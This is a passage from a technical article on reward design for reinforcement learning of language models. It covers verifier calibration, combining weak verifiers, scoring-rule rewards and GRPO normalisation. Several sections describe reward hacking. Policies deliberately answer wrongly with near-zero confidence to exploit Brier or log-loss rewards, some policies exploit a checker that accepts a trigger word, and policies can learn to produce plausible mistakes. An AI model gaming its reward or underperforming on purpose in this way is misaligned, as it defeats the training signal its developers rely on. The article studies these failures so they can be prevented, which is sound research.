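| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | – | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The calibration fitted on mathematics helped the decision model in every domain but made the token-probability judge worse in all four new domains, most of all on following instructions. Since the correction lowers most scores, the judge's raw scores on that task were probably too low already. A calibration that works in one domain can make scores worse in another, and detecting this requires labels from the new domain.

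Even for the decision model, the curve fitted to mathematics barely helped on code. It turns a raw score of 0.9 into 0.85, so programs with raw scores above 0.9 still got at least 0.85, though only 74% of them were right. In mathematics, 87% of answers with raw scores above 0.9 were right, so no single curve can suit both.

Fitting on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, and it beat the mathematics fit in 19 of 20 random splits. The scores now match the programs' actual correctness more closely, but this doesn't help the verifier find the broken ones. Calibration doesn't change the ranking, and it lowers the scores of good programs along with those of the broken programs ranked near them.

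A change in the policy's success rate can also undo a calibration, even within one domain. The shift b partly reflects the 36% of answers that were right in the fitting data. If the verifier treats right answers and wrong answers just as before but the success rate changes, the new shift should be

b_new = b + log-odds(new success rate) − log-odds(old success rate)

For a policy that is right 20% of the time, b falls from −0.556 to −1.367, and the raw score of 0.90 should become 0.71 instead of 0.85. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on problems the policy mostly failed, they found that the decision model's calibrated scores were too high.

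### Training the verifier to be calibrated

Rescaling uses only the raw score, so it gives the same correction to an easy sum and a hard proof that both scored 0.9. Further training lets the verifier also use the text of the problem and the response. Park and colleagues did this for process reward models that estimate the chance of eventual success. They used success rates on 500 problems from the MATH training set as targets, and measured them as in their tests, with eight traces per problem and eight continuations per step.

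They then trained a small set of added parameters and gave the model three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. For quantile β, an output r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the output is a cautious value that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the loss penalizes both errors equally and the output estimates the median, which Park and colleagues used as the calibrated score.

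Training reduced the ECE for all six policies on both test sets, but by very different amounts. It fell from 0.508 to 0.069 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME problems and from 0.279 to 0.094 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, but only from 0.155 to 0.141 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on MATH500. The AIME results are encouraging because the calibration data contained no AIME problems. But the policies fail most of those problems, so a model that learned to give low scores to hard-looking problems would also have a low ECE. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression often helped with weak policies, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but usually failed on AIME.

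Better calibration helped when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts to make. With the cautious 10% output, Llama-3.2-1B solved 46.2% of MATH500, compared with 22.8% with uncalibrated scores. This was close to the 47.6% it solved with all 64 attempts, and it used 64% as many attempts. They still used the original scores to pick the best attempt, because further training, unlike rescaling, can change the ranking.

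This method takes far more work than collecting 100 labels. If the average trace has ten steps, 500 problems require 320,000 continuations, and a program has to check every final answer. The mean success rate would also suit a reward better than the median. Suppose that among similar-looking steps, 60% never lead to a right answer and the other 40% lead to one 80% of the time. The median success rate is 0, but a calibrated score would be the mean, 0.32. Training on squared error would move the score toward the mean.

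A verifier that writes its score as text can learn calibration through reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues rewarded their Explanatory Verifier with a version of log loss. The training program converts each rating v, from 0 to 10, to

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

The reward for that rating is log p̂ if the solution is right and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong, and the program adds the rewards for the two solutions. The conversion squeezes the whole scale into the range from 0.1 to 0.9, although Garg and colleagues call it a clamp. The worst reward is therefore finite, at log 0.1, or about −2.3.

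The reward is highest on average when p̂ equals the true probability. Because of the squeeze, a solution with a 70% chance of being right should therefore get a rating of 7.5, and dividing that rating by 10 would overstate its chances. A developer should use p̂ as the score and read a rating of 10 only as "at least 90%". Before training, only about half of the solutions rated 10 were right. After training, the ratings spread across the scale and matched actual accuracy much more closely on a calibration plot, though Garg and colleagues give no ECE to compare with other methods.

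### Combining weak verifiers

A developer with several mediocre verifiers can combine their verdicts into one probability. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that does this with up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges. Weaver converts each verifier's score to a yes-or-no vote, discards verifiers that seem uninformative, and applies Bayes' rule to the remaining votes.

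Suppose half of all responses are right, and three verifiers have these acceptance rates:

| Verifier | Accepts right responses | Accepts wrong responses | Vote | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | Yes | × 4.5 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Yes | × 2 |
| C | 70% | 30% | No | × 0.43 |

The odds start at 1 and end at about 3.9, which is a probability of 0.79. If only 20% of responses were right, the same votes would give a probability of 0.49. The average of the votes would be 0.67 in both cases.

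The acceptance rates normally have to come from labelled responses, but Weaver estimates them mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that verifiers err independently once the correctness of the response is fixed. If π is the share of right responses, aᵢ the rate at which verifier i accepts right responses and bᵢ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, then

Pr(i and j both accept) = π aᵢaⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢbⱼ

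The left side needs no labels. Each pair of verifiers gives one such equation, and each verifier's acceptance rate gives another. Three verifiers therefore give six equations for six unknown rates, which is enough to solve for them if the verifiers are better than chance. Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate π.

Assuming that the verifiers are independent can make the combined score overconfident. If verifier B nearly always makes the same mistakes as A, its vote adds almost no information, and the probability in the example should be about 0.66 instead of 0.79. Language models often share mistakes, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of adding more verifiers to biases that the verifiers share on hard examples. The combined score should therefore be tested for calibration like any other score.

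Unlike rescaling, combining verifiers can improve the ranking, because each one may catch different errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to choose among 100 responses from Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. It picked a correct response 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect selector. These results come from choosing answers after training, so they don't show whether the score would stay reliable as a training reward. Running dozens of verifiers on every response would be slow, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate the combined score kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

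### When the policy scores its own answers

The verifiers above judge responses that another model wrote, so their scores can't change whether a response is right. This makes a proper scoring rule a safe reward for them, because they can only increase their reward by better estimating the probability that a response is right.

A policy that states its confidence in its own answers can also lower its Brier penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong. Under the Brier score alone, a policy that has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its penalty is 0, because it is perfectly calibrated even though its answers are always wrong.

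Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a reward for being right. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

If a policy's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when it outputs a confidence of q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

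The bonus doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Write f(q) for the total reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) for a wrong one. An honest policy earns, on average,

W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

Its derivative is

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The term in square brackets is zero because stating q = p maximises the expected reward, so W′(p) = f(p) − g(p). Better answers therefore earn a higher expected reward only if a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Under the Brier score, a right answer with very low confidence scores up to 1 less than a wrong one at the same confidence, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under log loss, this gap grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

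A bounded rule can still fail if it has too much weight. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on four data sets. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which may be missing. H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the expected log loss of an honest policy. "Giving up" means answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence near 0.

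| Reward | f(q) − g(q) | Average reward if honest | Giving up pays if p is | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | p | never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 2q | p² | never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 4q − 1 | 2p² − p | below 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 1 + log(q/(1 − q)) | p − H(p) | below 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
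| Brier score only | 2q − 1 | −p(1 − p) | below 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | log(q/(1 − q)) | −H(p) | below 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls in the order that the theory predicts, with the largest proportional drop on hard questions, where giving up is most often worthwhile. Some trained policies answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With either scoring rule alone, accuracy was at most 0.03% on all four data sets.

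Policies don't always find the loophole when the reward includes correctness, so a good result on one data set doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe on another. Doubling the weight of the Brier score made almost no difference to accuracy on one mathematics set but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Damani and colleagues also saw mixed results with a reward that combined correctness with log loss. On a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, their 7-billion-parameter policy gave up on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the same reward gave 59.5% accuracy, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier score.

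Developers who prefer log loss can reduce its weight and limit the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues show that with a weight of about 0.19, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one for every confidence above 1/203. With this weight, accuracy was 62.7% on the easy questions and 20.9% on the hard ones, both within a tenth of a point of the results from rewarding correctness alone. Developers can also apply the calibration reward only to the tokens that state and explain the confidence, so that it can't directly change the answer. When Damani and colleagues trained this way with the Brier score alone, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but it fell to zero when the same reward was applied to the whole response.

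RLCR improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.03 and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a policy trained on correctness alone. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 compared with 0.26, and accuracy was about equal. The training still needs a reliable answer check, because the policy learns the probability that its answer will pass the check. To reduce checking errors, Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers.

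A separate verifier can do as well as RLCR on familiar problems. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier with log loss to judge the answers of the correctness-only policy. On mathematics, its ECE equalled RLCR's and its AUROC was higher, 0.78 compared with 0.67. When both were trained on HotpotQA and tested on six unfamiliar data sets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 compared with 0.58, but its ECE was still 0.21. Even a policy trained to state calibrated confidence therefore needs fresh labels when the questions change.

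## Choosing between a threshold, a sampled verdict and the probability itself

A calibrated score still has to become a reward. If a verifier gives a response the score s, the developer has three simple options:

1. A threshold pays 1 if s is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise.
2. A sampled verdict pays 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s.
3. A soft reward pays s itself.

Suppose a verifier gives a response a score of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward is always 1. With a sampled verdict, the reward is 1 about seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. With the probability itself, the reward is always 0.7.

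When a developer asks a language model for a written verdict, the temperature setting determines whether that verdict is thresholded or sampled, though the developer may not notice the choice. At a temperature near 0, the model writes whichever verdict is more likely, which amounts to a threshold at 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it writes a pass with probability s. At temperatures in between, it still samples, but picks the more likely verdict more often than it would at 1. At 0.5, for example, a score of 0.8 becomes a pass with probability 0.94. The binary reward that Su and colleagues use is a sampled verdict, so it differs from their soft reward only in the random draw.

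A judge that writes a critique first also gives a sampled verdict each time it runs, and averaging several runs moves the reward closer to the probability itself. AdvancedMathBench's rule instead requires a proof to pass all eight checks. If a proof passes each check independently with probability s, it passes overall with probability s⁸, which is 0.43 when s = 0.9 and 0.004 when s = 0.5.

### What the random draw costs

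Write b for the sampled verdict. Its average is 1 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = s, the same as the soft reward. Since b² = b, its variance is

Var(b | s) = s − s² = s(1 − s)

Sampling a verdict adds variance that the soft reward doesn't have, because the soft reward is always the same for a given score. The added variance is largest at s = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at s = 0.99. Averaging K independent verdicts divides this variance by K.

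Replacing a random quantity with its expected value, given what is already known, keeps the average the same and never increases the variance. This general principle is called the Rao–Blackwell theorem. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the technique as established in reinforcement learning generally, but only starting to be used explicitly in language model training. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that variance falls in a related case, where the expected reward replaces the reward for an answer sampled from the policy. VeriFree uses the same idea.

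Su and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of soft rewards to their being more conservative in ambiguous cases. They say the choice matters little in mathematics because the verifier is nearly always confident there, which fits the formula, since s(1 − s) is tiny when s is near 0 or 1. Soft scores are more conservative than a threshold, which rounds 0.6 up to 1. But a sampled verdict also gives such a response an average reward of 0.6, so any advantage over sampling has to come from lower noise.

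### What calibration buys

Let a be the policy's accuracy, and let y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the score is calibrated on the policy's own responses, the average of y among responses with score s is s. Averaging over all scores gives

mean reward = E[s] = E[y] = a

for both the soft reward and the sampled verdict. The developer can then read the policy's accuracy off the reward curve without an answer key. A threshold loses this property. If half of the responses score 0.9 and half score 0.6, the policy is right 75% of the time, but a cutoff of 0.5 pays 1 for everything.

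For learning, the average matters less than the difference between right and wrong responses. Call this the gap:

G = E[s | correct] − E[s | wrong]

After the training program subtracts the mean reward, a correct response has an average advantage of (1 − a)G and a wrong one has −aG. Calibration makes it possible to compute G from the scores alone. Because the average of y at each score is s, E[s × y] = E[s²]. Therefore

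E[s | correct] = E[s²] / a

E[s | wrong] = (a − E[s²]) / (1 − a)

Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying gives

G = (E[s²] − a²) / (a(1 − a)) = Var(s) / (a(1 − a))

A constant score has no variance, so its gap is 0. A perfect verifier outputs only 0 and 1, so its variance is a(1 − a) and its gap is 1. Other calibrated verifiers have gaps between 0 and 1, which grow with the variance of their scores.

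The Brier score of a calibrated verifier is a(1 − a) − Var(s), so the gap is also 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a)). This formula roughly converts test results into training signal. On PPE, Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model had a Brier score of 0.184 after calibration, and the token-probability judge had 0.222. With 47% of the answers correct, and ignoring the remaining calibration error, the gaps would be about 0.26 and 0.11, so the decision model would give more than twice the signal.

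Those figures pool all the questions, but GRPO depends on the variance and accuracy within each question. The calibration also has to hold for the current policy, and reward model scores drift as the policy improves, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

### Two levels and three

Suppose a calibrated verifier gives half of a policy's responses a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Accuracy is 0.5 and the variance of the scores is 0.09, so the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong responses is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Calculating the two averages directly gives the same gap. Among correct responses, 80% have the high score, so their average is 0.68. Among wrong responses, 20% do, so their average is 0.32.

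How fast a policy can learn depends on both the gap and how much rewards vary among responses that are equally right or equally wrong. This variation appears in the table as noise, which is the square root of the average reward variance within the correct and wrong groups, weighted by group size. The last four rows add a third level, with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally common.

| Score levels | Reward | Mean if correct | Mean if wrong | Gap | Noise | Gap ÷ noise |
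|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Soft | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| Two | Sampled | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Two | Cutoff at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Three | Soft | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| Three | Sampled | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Three | Cutoff at 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Three | Cutoff at 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

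When the verifier gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, sampling a pass-or-fail verdict leaves the gap in average reward between right and wrong responses the same as using the probability itself (the soft reward), but roughly doubles the noise. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of responses, so the sampled verdict needs nearly four times as many responses to separate right from wrong as reliably. The threshold is no more reliable than the soft reward, even though its gap is larger, at 0.6, because turning 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1 stretches the gap and the noise by the same factor.

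With three levels, a cutoff has to group the middle responses with either the bad ones or the good ones. A cutoff of 0.65 gives no reward to a response that is right half the time, the same as one that is right a fifth of the time. A cutoff of 0.35 gives it the same reward as one that is right four times in five. Either way, training needs about 44% more responses than with the soft reward to get an equally reliable signal. The loss from sampling the verdict is still much larger.

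No cutoff or other rule that uses only the score can beat a calibrated soft reward on this measure. Let f(s) be any reward computed from the score, and let ρ be its correlation with correctness. Then

(gap ÷ noise)² = ρ² / ((1 − ρ²) × a(1 − a))

so the ratio rises with ρ. For a calibrated score, the covariance of f with correctness equals its covariance with s. The correlation is therefore highest when f is a straight-line function of s. With two levels every increasing function is a straight line, which is why the threshold loses nothing there.

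Poor calibration may do little harm by this measure if the ranking is right. If the three-level verifier reported 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the gap would shrink from 0.24 to 0.08, but the noise would shrink too. The ratio of gap to noise would fall only from 1.12 to 1.05, still higher than with either cutoff. The developer would mainly lose the ability to read accuracy from the mean reward. The smaller gap would also matter if nothing later in training rescaled the rewards.

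A threshold can also favour the wrong method of solving a problem. Suppose one method always produces answers that score 0.6, while another produces answers that score 0.95 half the time and 0.45 half the time. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the first method is right 60% of the time and the second 70%. A cutoff of 0.5 gives the first method a reward of 1 every time and the second an average of 0.5. If the policy can choose the method but not which score its answer gets, the threshold rewards it for choosing the less accurate method. The soft reward averages 0.6 for the first method and 0.7 for the second, so it favours the more accurate one.

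### The gap and the binary verifier

For a pass-or-fail verifier, the gap is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false positive and false negative rates. The soft reward in the two-level example has the same gap as a binary verifier with 32% false positives and 32% false negatives. Sampling verdicts from the scores would produce exactly those error rates.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that J exactly scales the expected reward update if the training program does not divide by the standard deviation. The proof assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on the question and on whether the response is correct. A real verifier's score may also depend on length or style, in which case training rewards those features too.

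Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* how closely learning follows J. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped unit-test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
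|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 have equal gaps but different results, and noise is a likely reason. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a 70% false positive rate randomises the rewards of the 87% of responses that are wrong, while a 70% false negative rate randomises only the rewards of the few correct ones. The ratio of gap to noise is about 0.7 with the false positives and 1.8 with the false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what the runs show.

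The size of the gap can matter separately from the noise, because many training programs penalize moving too far from the starting model, and a small gap gives the reward less weight against that penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues correct for this by estimating the error rates and replacing each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J. Once the program subtracts the group mean, the constant cancels and every advantage is multiplied by 1/J.

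This correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 52.5% to 59.2% when the thresholded judge was AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The estimated J was 0.588, so the correction gave the reward 1.7 times as much weight. A developer who replaces a threshold with a soft reward may need a similar adjustment, because the soft reward's smaller gap would otherwise weaken the updates.

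### Where to put the cutoff

A developer who uses a threshold has to decide which errors to accept. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested the reward model AceMath-7B-RM at four cutoffs on 750 responses, about half of them correct. The responses came from three models answering 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check with rules. The reward model's raw scores are not probabilities, so the cutoffs can exceed 1.

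For each cutoff, the table also lists J and the ratio of gap to noise that the same error rates would produce for policies with three different success rates.

| Cutoff | Recall | False positives | J | Gap ÷ noise, 10% correct | Gap ÷ noise, 50% correct | Gap ÷ noise, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
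| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 7 removes more than half of the false positives but also rejects another 29% of the correct responses. These effects nearly cancel, so J is almost the same at both cutoffs. J is highest at cutoffs between them, but with 750 responses, differences of a few hundredths could be chance.

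The best cutoff depends on how often the policy is right. A strict cutoff works better when most responses are wrong, because false positives then cause most of the noise. Once most responses are right, most of the noise comes from false negatives and a lenient cutoff works better. A cutoff chosen at the start of training can therefore become too strict as the policy improves, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change too, because a stronger policy makes different mistakes.

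Precision rises steadily with the cutoff, from 67.7% to 78.5%, so choosing by precision alone would favour 7, the cutoff with the lowest J. In the same test, one rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. Its J of 0.68 was higher than the reward model's at any cutoff. Another version of the rule accepted only 38.6% of the correct responses and had a J of 0.37, lower than the reward model's at all four cutoffs.

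A cutoff's error rates also depend on the responses being scored. El Mansouri and colleagues measured 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives for AceMath-7B-RM on grade-school problems. The false negative rate is close to the 37.6% that Tao and colleagues found at a cutoff of 7, but the false positive rate is about a ninth as high. El Mansouri and colleagues used easier problems, and they made the wrong responses by changing some numbers in correct solutions. A policy's real mistakes are probably harder to spot.

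A cutoff is the right choice when the score decides whether to do something. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a program that generates responses, scores them cheaply and pays for an expensive check only when a response seems worth it. It stops at the first response that passes. If generating and scoring a response costs c_g, checking it costs c_v, and s is the probability of passing, the best policy is to check a response when s exceeds the value τ that solves

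c_v × E[max(s − τ, 0)] = τ × c_g

For the verifier with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, τ is 0.67 if a check takes 10 units of work and a new response takes 1, so the program should check only the responses that score 0.8. Finding a correct response then takes 15 units on average, compared with 22 if the program checks everything. If a check takes 1 unit and a new response takes 10, τ is 0.05 and the program should check every response. The program needs a cutoff because it cannot run part of a check, whereas a training reward can take any value.

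### Paying for plausible mistakes

The main argument against soft rewards is that they reward plausible wrong answers. A strict pass-or-fail check gives a wrong answer no reward. If a verifier instead assigns that answer a 60% probability of being correct, the policy receives a reward of 0.6 every time it writes it, so it could learn to produce convincing mistakes.

Compared with using the probability itself as the reward, sampling a verdict adds no protection against a policy that exploits the verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This could suggest that random rewards are safer, but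 Gupta and Joshi attribute it to the trigger's low advantage. A soft reward of 0.5 for every response with the trigger would have the same average advantage.

The better reply to the objection is that only the differences between scores in the same comparison matter. Suppose four responses to the coin problem end in "1/2", "0.5", "1/4" and "3/4", and the verifier scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.65, so the advantages before any division are +0.25, +0.25, −0.05 and −0.45. Training makes "1/4" less likely even though it scores 0.6, because that is below the mean. Adding 0.05 to every score would change none of the advantages.

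This reply fails when no better answer is present. If all four responses are wrong and score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.3 and the most plausible mistake gets an advantage of +0.3. Sampled verdicts would give it the same advantage on average. A cutoff at 0.7 would give all four responses 0 and leave the policy unchanged, but a cutoff at 0.5 would be worse than the soft reward, giving the mistake an advantage of +0.75.

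Calibration limits this harm only on average. If responses that score 0.6 are right 60% of the time, favouring them over responses that score 0.2 is reasonable across many questions. But on a particular question, the policy may make the same convincing mistake in every group, and the verifier may score it too highly every time. A high cutoff gives no reward to mistakes that score below it, but it also rejects correct answers in that range.

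Neither a cutoff nor a soft reward helps when the verifier scores a wrong answer higher than a right one. For example, a broken program that looks convincing can pass almost any cutoff and outrank a working one. Catching it requires other evidence, such as test results from running the code.

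## Graded rewards when answers are compared in groups

The advantages in the last coin example come from subtracting the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division changes little with pass-or-fail verdicts, but with graded rewards it can turn a trivial difference in score into a full-sized update.

### How the division enlarges small differences

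Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, all correctly. The verifier scores seven answers 0.98 and the eighth 0.96. The table compares the eighth answer with the only wrong answer in a group of eight scored with a binary reward.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of the odd one out, without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of 0.98, one of 0.96 | 0.0066 | −0.0175 | −2.65 |
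| Seven of 1, one of 0 | 0.331 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

The division makes training push down the right answer that scored 0.96 as hard as the wrong answer. Without it, training would push the wrong answer down 50 times as hard as the right one.

This happens because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards in a group. The squared advantages of eight responses add up to 8 however close together the scores are, unless all the scores are identical. The small constant ε in the formula does little to change this. With ε = 0.0001, the eighth answer's advantage is still −2.61.

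The division also makes soft rewards and sampled verdicts give different average advantages, which would otherwise be equal. If the verifier sampled verdicts from the scores above, all eight answers would pass together in 83% of draws, and those groups would have no effect. Over all possible draws, the eighth answer's advantage after division would average about −0.05, compared with −2.65 for the soft reward.

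Binary rewards avoid this problem because the spread of a mixed group can't be very small. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

When a group contains both passes and fails, the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards is smallest if only one response differs from the rest. That minimum is 0.33 for eight responses and 0.24 for 16, and the maximum is 0.5 for any group size. For groups of up to 16, dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies differences by between 2 and about 4. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that graded rewards have no such minimum, so the factor can be much larger, as in the example above, where it is 151.

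### Evidence on removing the division

Whether this enlargement does harm depends on what the small differences mean. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as the response's true quality f plus random noise with variance τ². The group's standard deviation is then roughly

s ≈ √(Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on every question. On one question the responses differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and on another they are equally good. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, typical advantages are about 0.30 in the first group and 0.01 in the second, so the second barely affects training. Dividing leaves the ranking within each group unchanged but makes typical advantages about 1 in both, so the second group's ranking, which is pure noise, gets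 about as much weight as the first's.

Groups like the second one can be common. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, 57% of the groups contained only right answers or only wrong ones. They used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, so small differences between scores in those groups had little influence. With the division, each of those groups would have counted as much as a mixed one. From an all-correct group, the policy would have learned to produce whatever kind of right answer the judge scored higher, which might mean sounder reasoning or only a certain length or notation.

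Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on 10,000 prompts from real users with scores from a preference model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from ArenaHard, another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. With two rewards that also gave credit for variety, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rates by 3.5 and 5.3 points, but on ArenaHard one rose by 6.6 points and the other fell by 0.9. These rewards were preference scores for open-ended prompts, so the gains may differ for a verifier that scores correctness. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics with binary rewards, the division made little difference.

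For binary rewards, one argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, is that it shifts weight toward questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of GRPO's update on a question is proportional to s. Without the division, it is proportional to s². In a group of eight answers, a question with four right answers therefore gets an update 1.5 times as large as a question with one right answer when GRPO divides, and 2.3 times as large when it doesn't.

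Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 questions, each with its own one-parameter policy. The average success rate on the hardest quarter reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. A real language model uses the same parameters for every question, so the difference may not carry over. The proof also covers only binary rewards. With graded rewards, a group with a small spread may contain a rare success or eight equally good answers.

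Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit. One of their rewards for recommending a title was the fraction of people answering the request who had named it. Suppose 40 people answered and, at a given position, only one of the model's eight lists has a title that anyone named. The division gives that list the same advantage whether one person named the title or all 40 did. In general, it can enlarge one person's vote by a factor equal to the number of people who answered.

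One run with this reward went badly wrong after about 850 steps, when the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its outputs had moved, jumped from 0.6 to 47. But with a different model and a control on list length, the same reward worked well with the division. The model's top 20 recommendations included 22.53% of the titles people had named, compared with 21.95% when the program divided by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the enlargement as a worst case, not the typical outcome.

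Wei, Pu and colleagues found that dividing by a group's standard deviation can be harmless even when it hugely enlarges small reward differences. They trained small neural networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. In the pendulum task with 5 actions, the standard deviation of a high-spread group (the 95th percentile) reached 300,000 times that of a low-spread group (the 5th percentile). In five of the six settings, the division changed the average score by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pendulum task with 25 actions, the version with the division scored lower.

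Wei and colleagues explain the contrast by how much data each task needed. In the shortest pendulum task, a batch of only four attempts nearly reached the best possible score, so it didn't matter that the division gave much of each update's weight to groups with little to learn from. With 25 actions, larger batches still improved the results, so the wasted weight hurt performance. Language model training is usually closer to the 25-action case. These rewards also came directly from the simulator, so the division had no verifier noise to enlarge.

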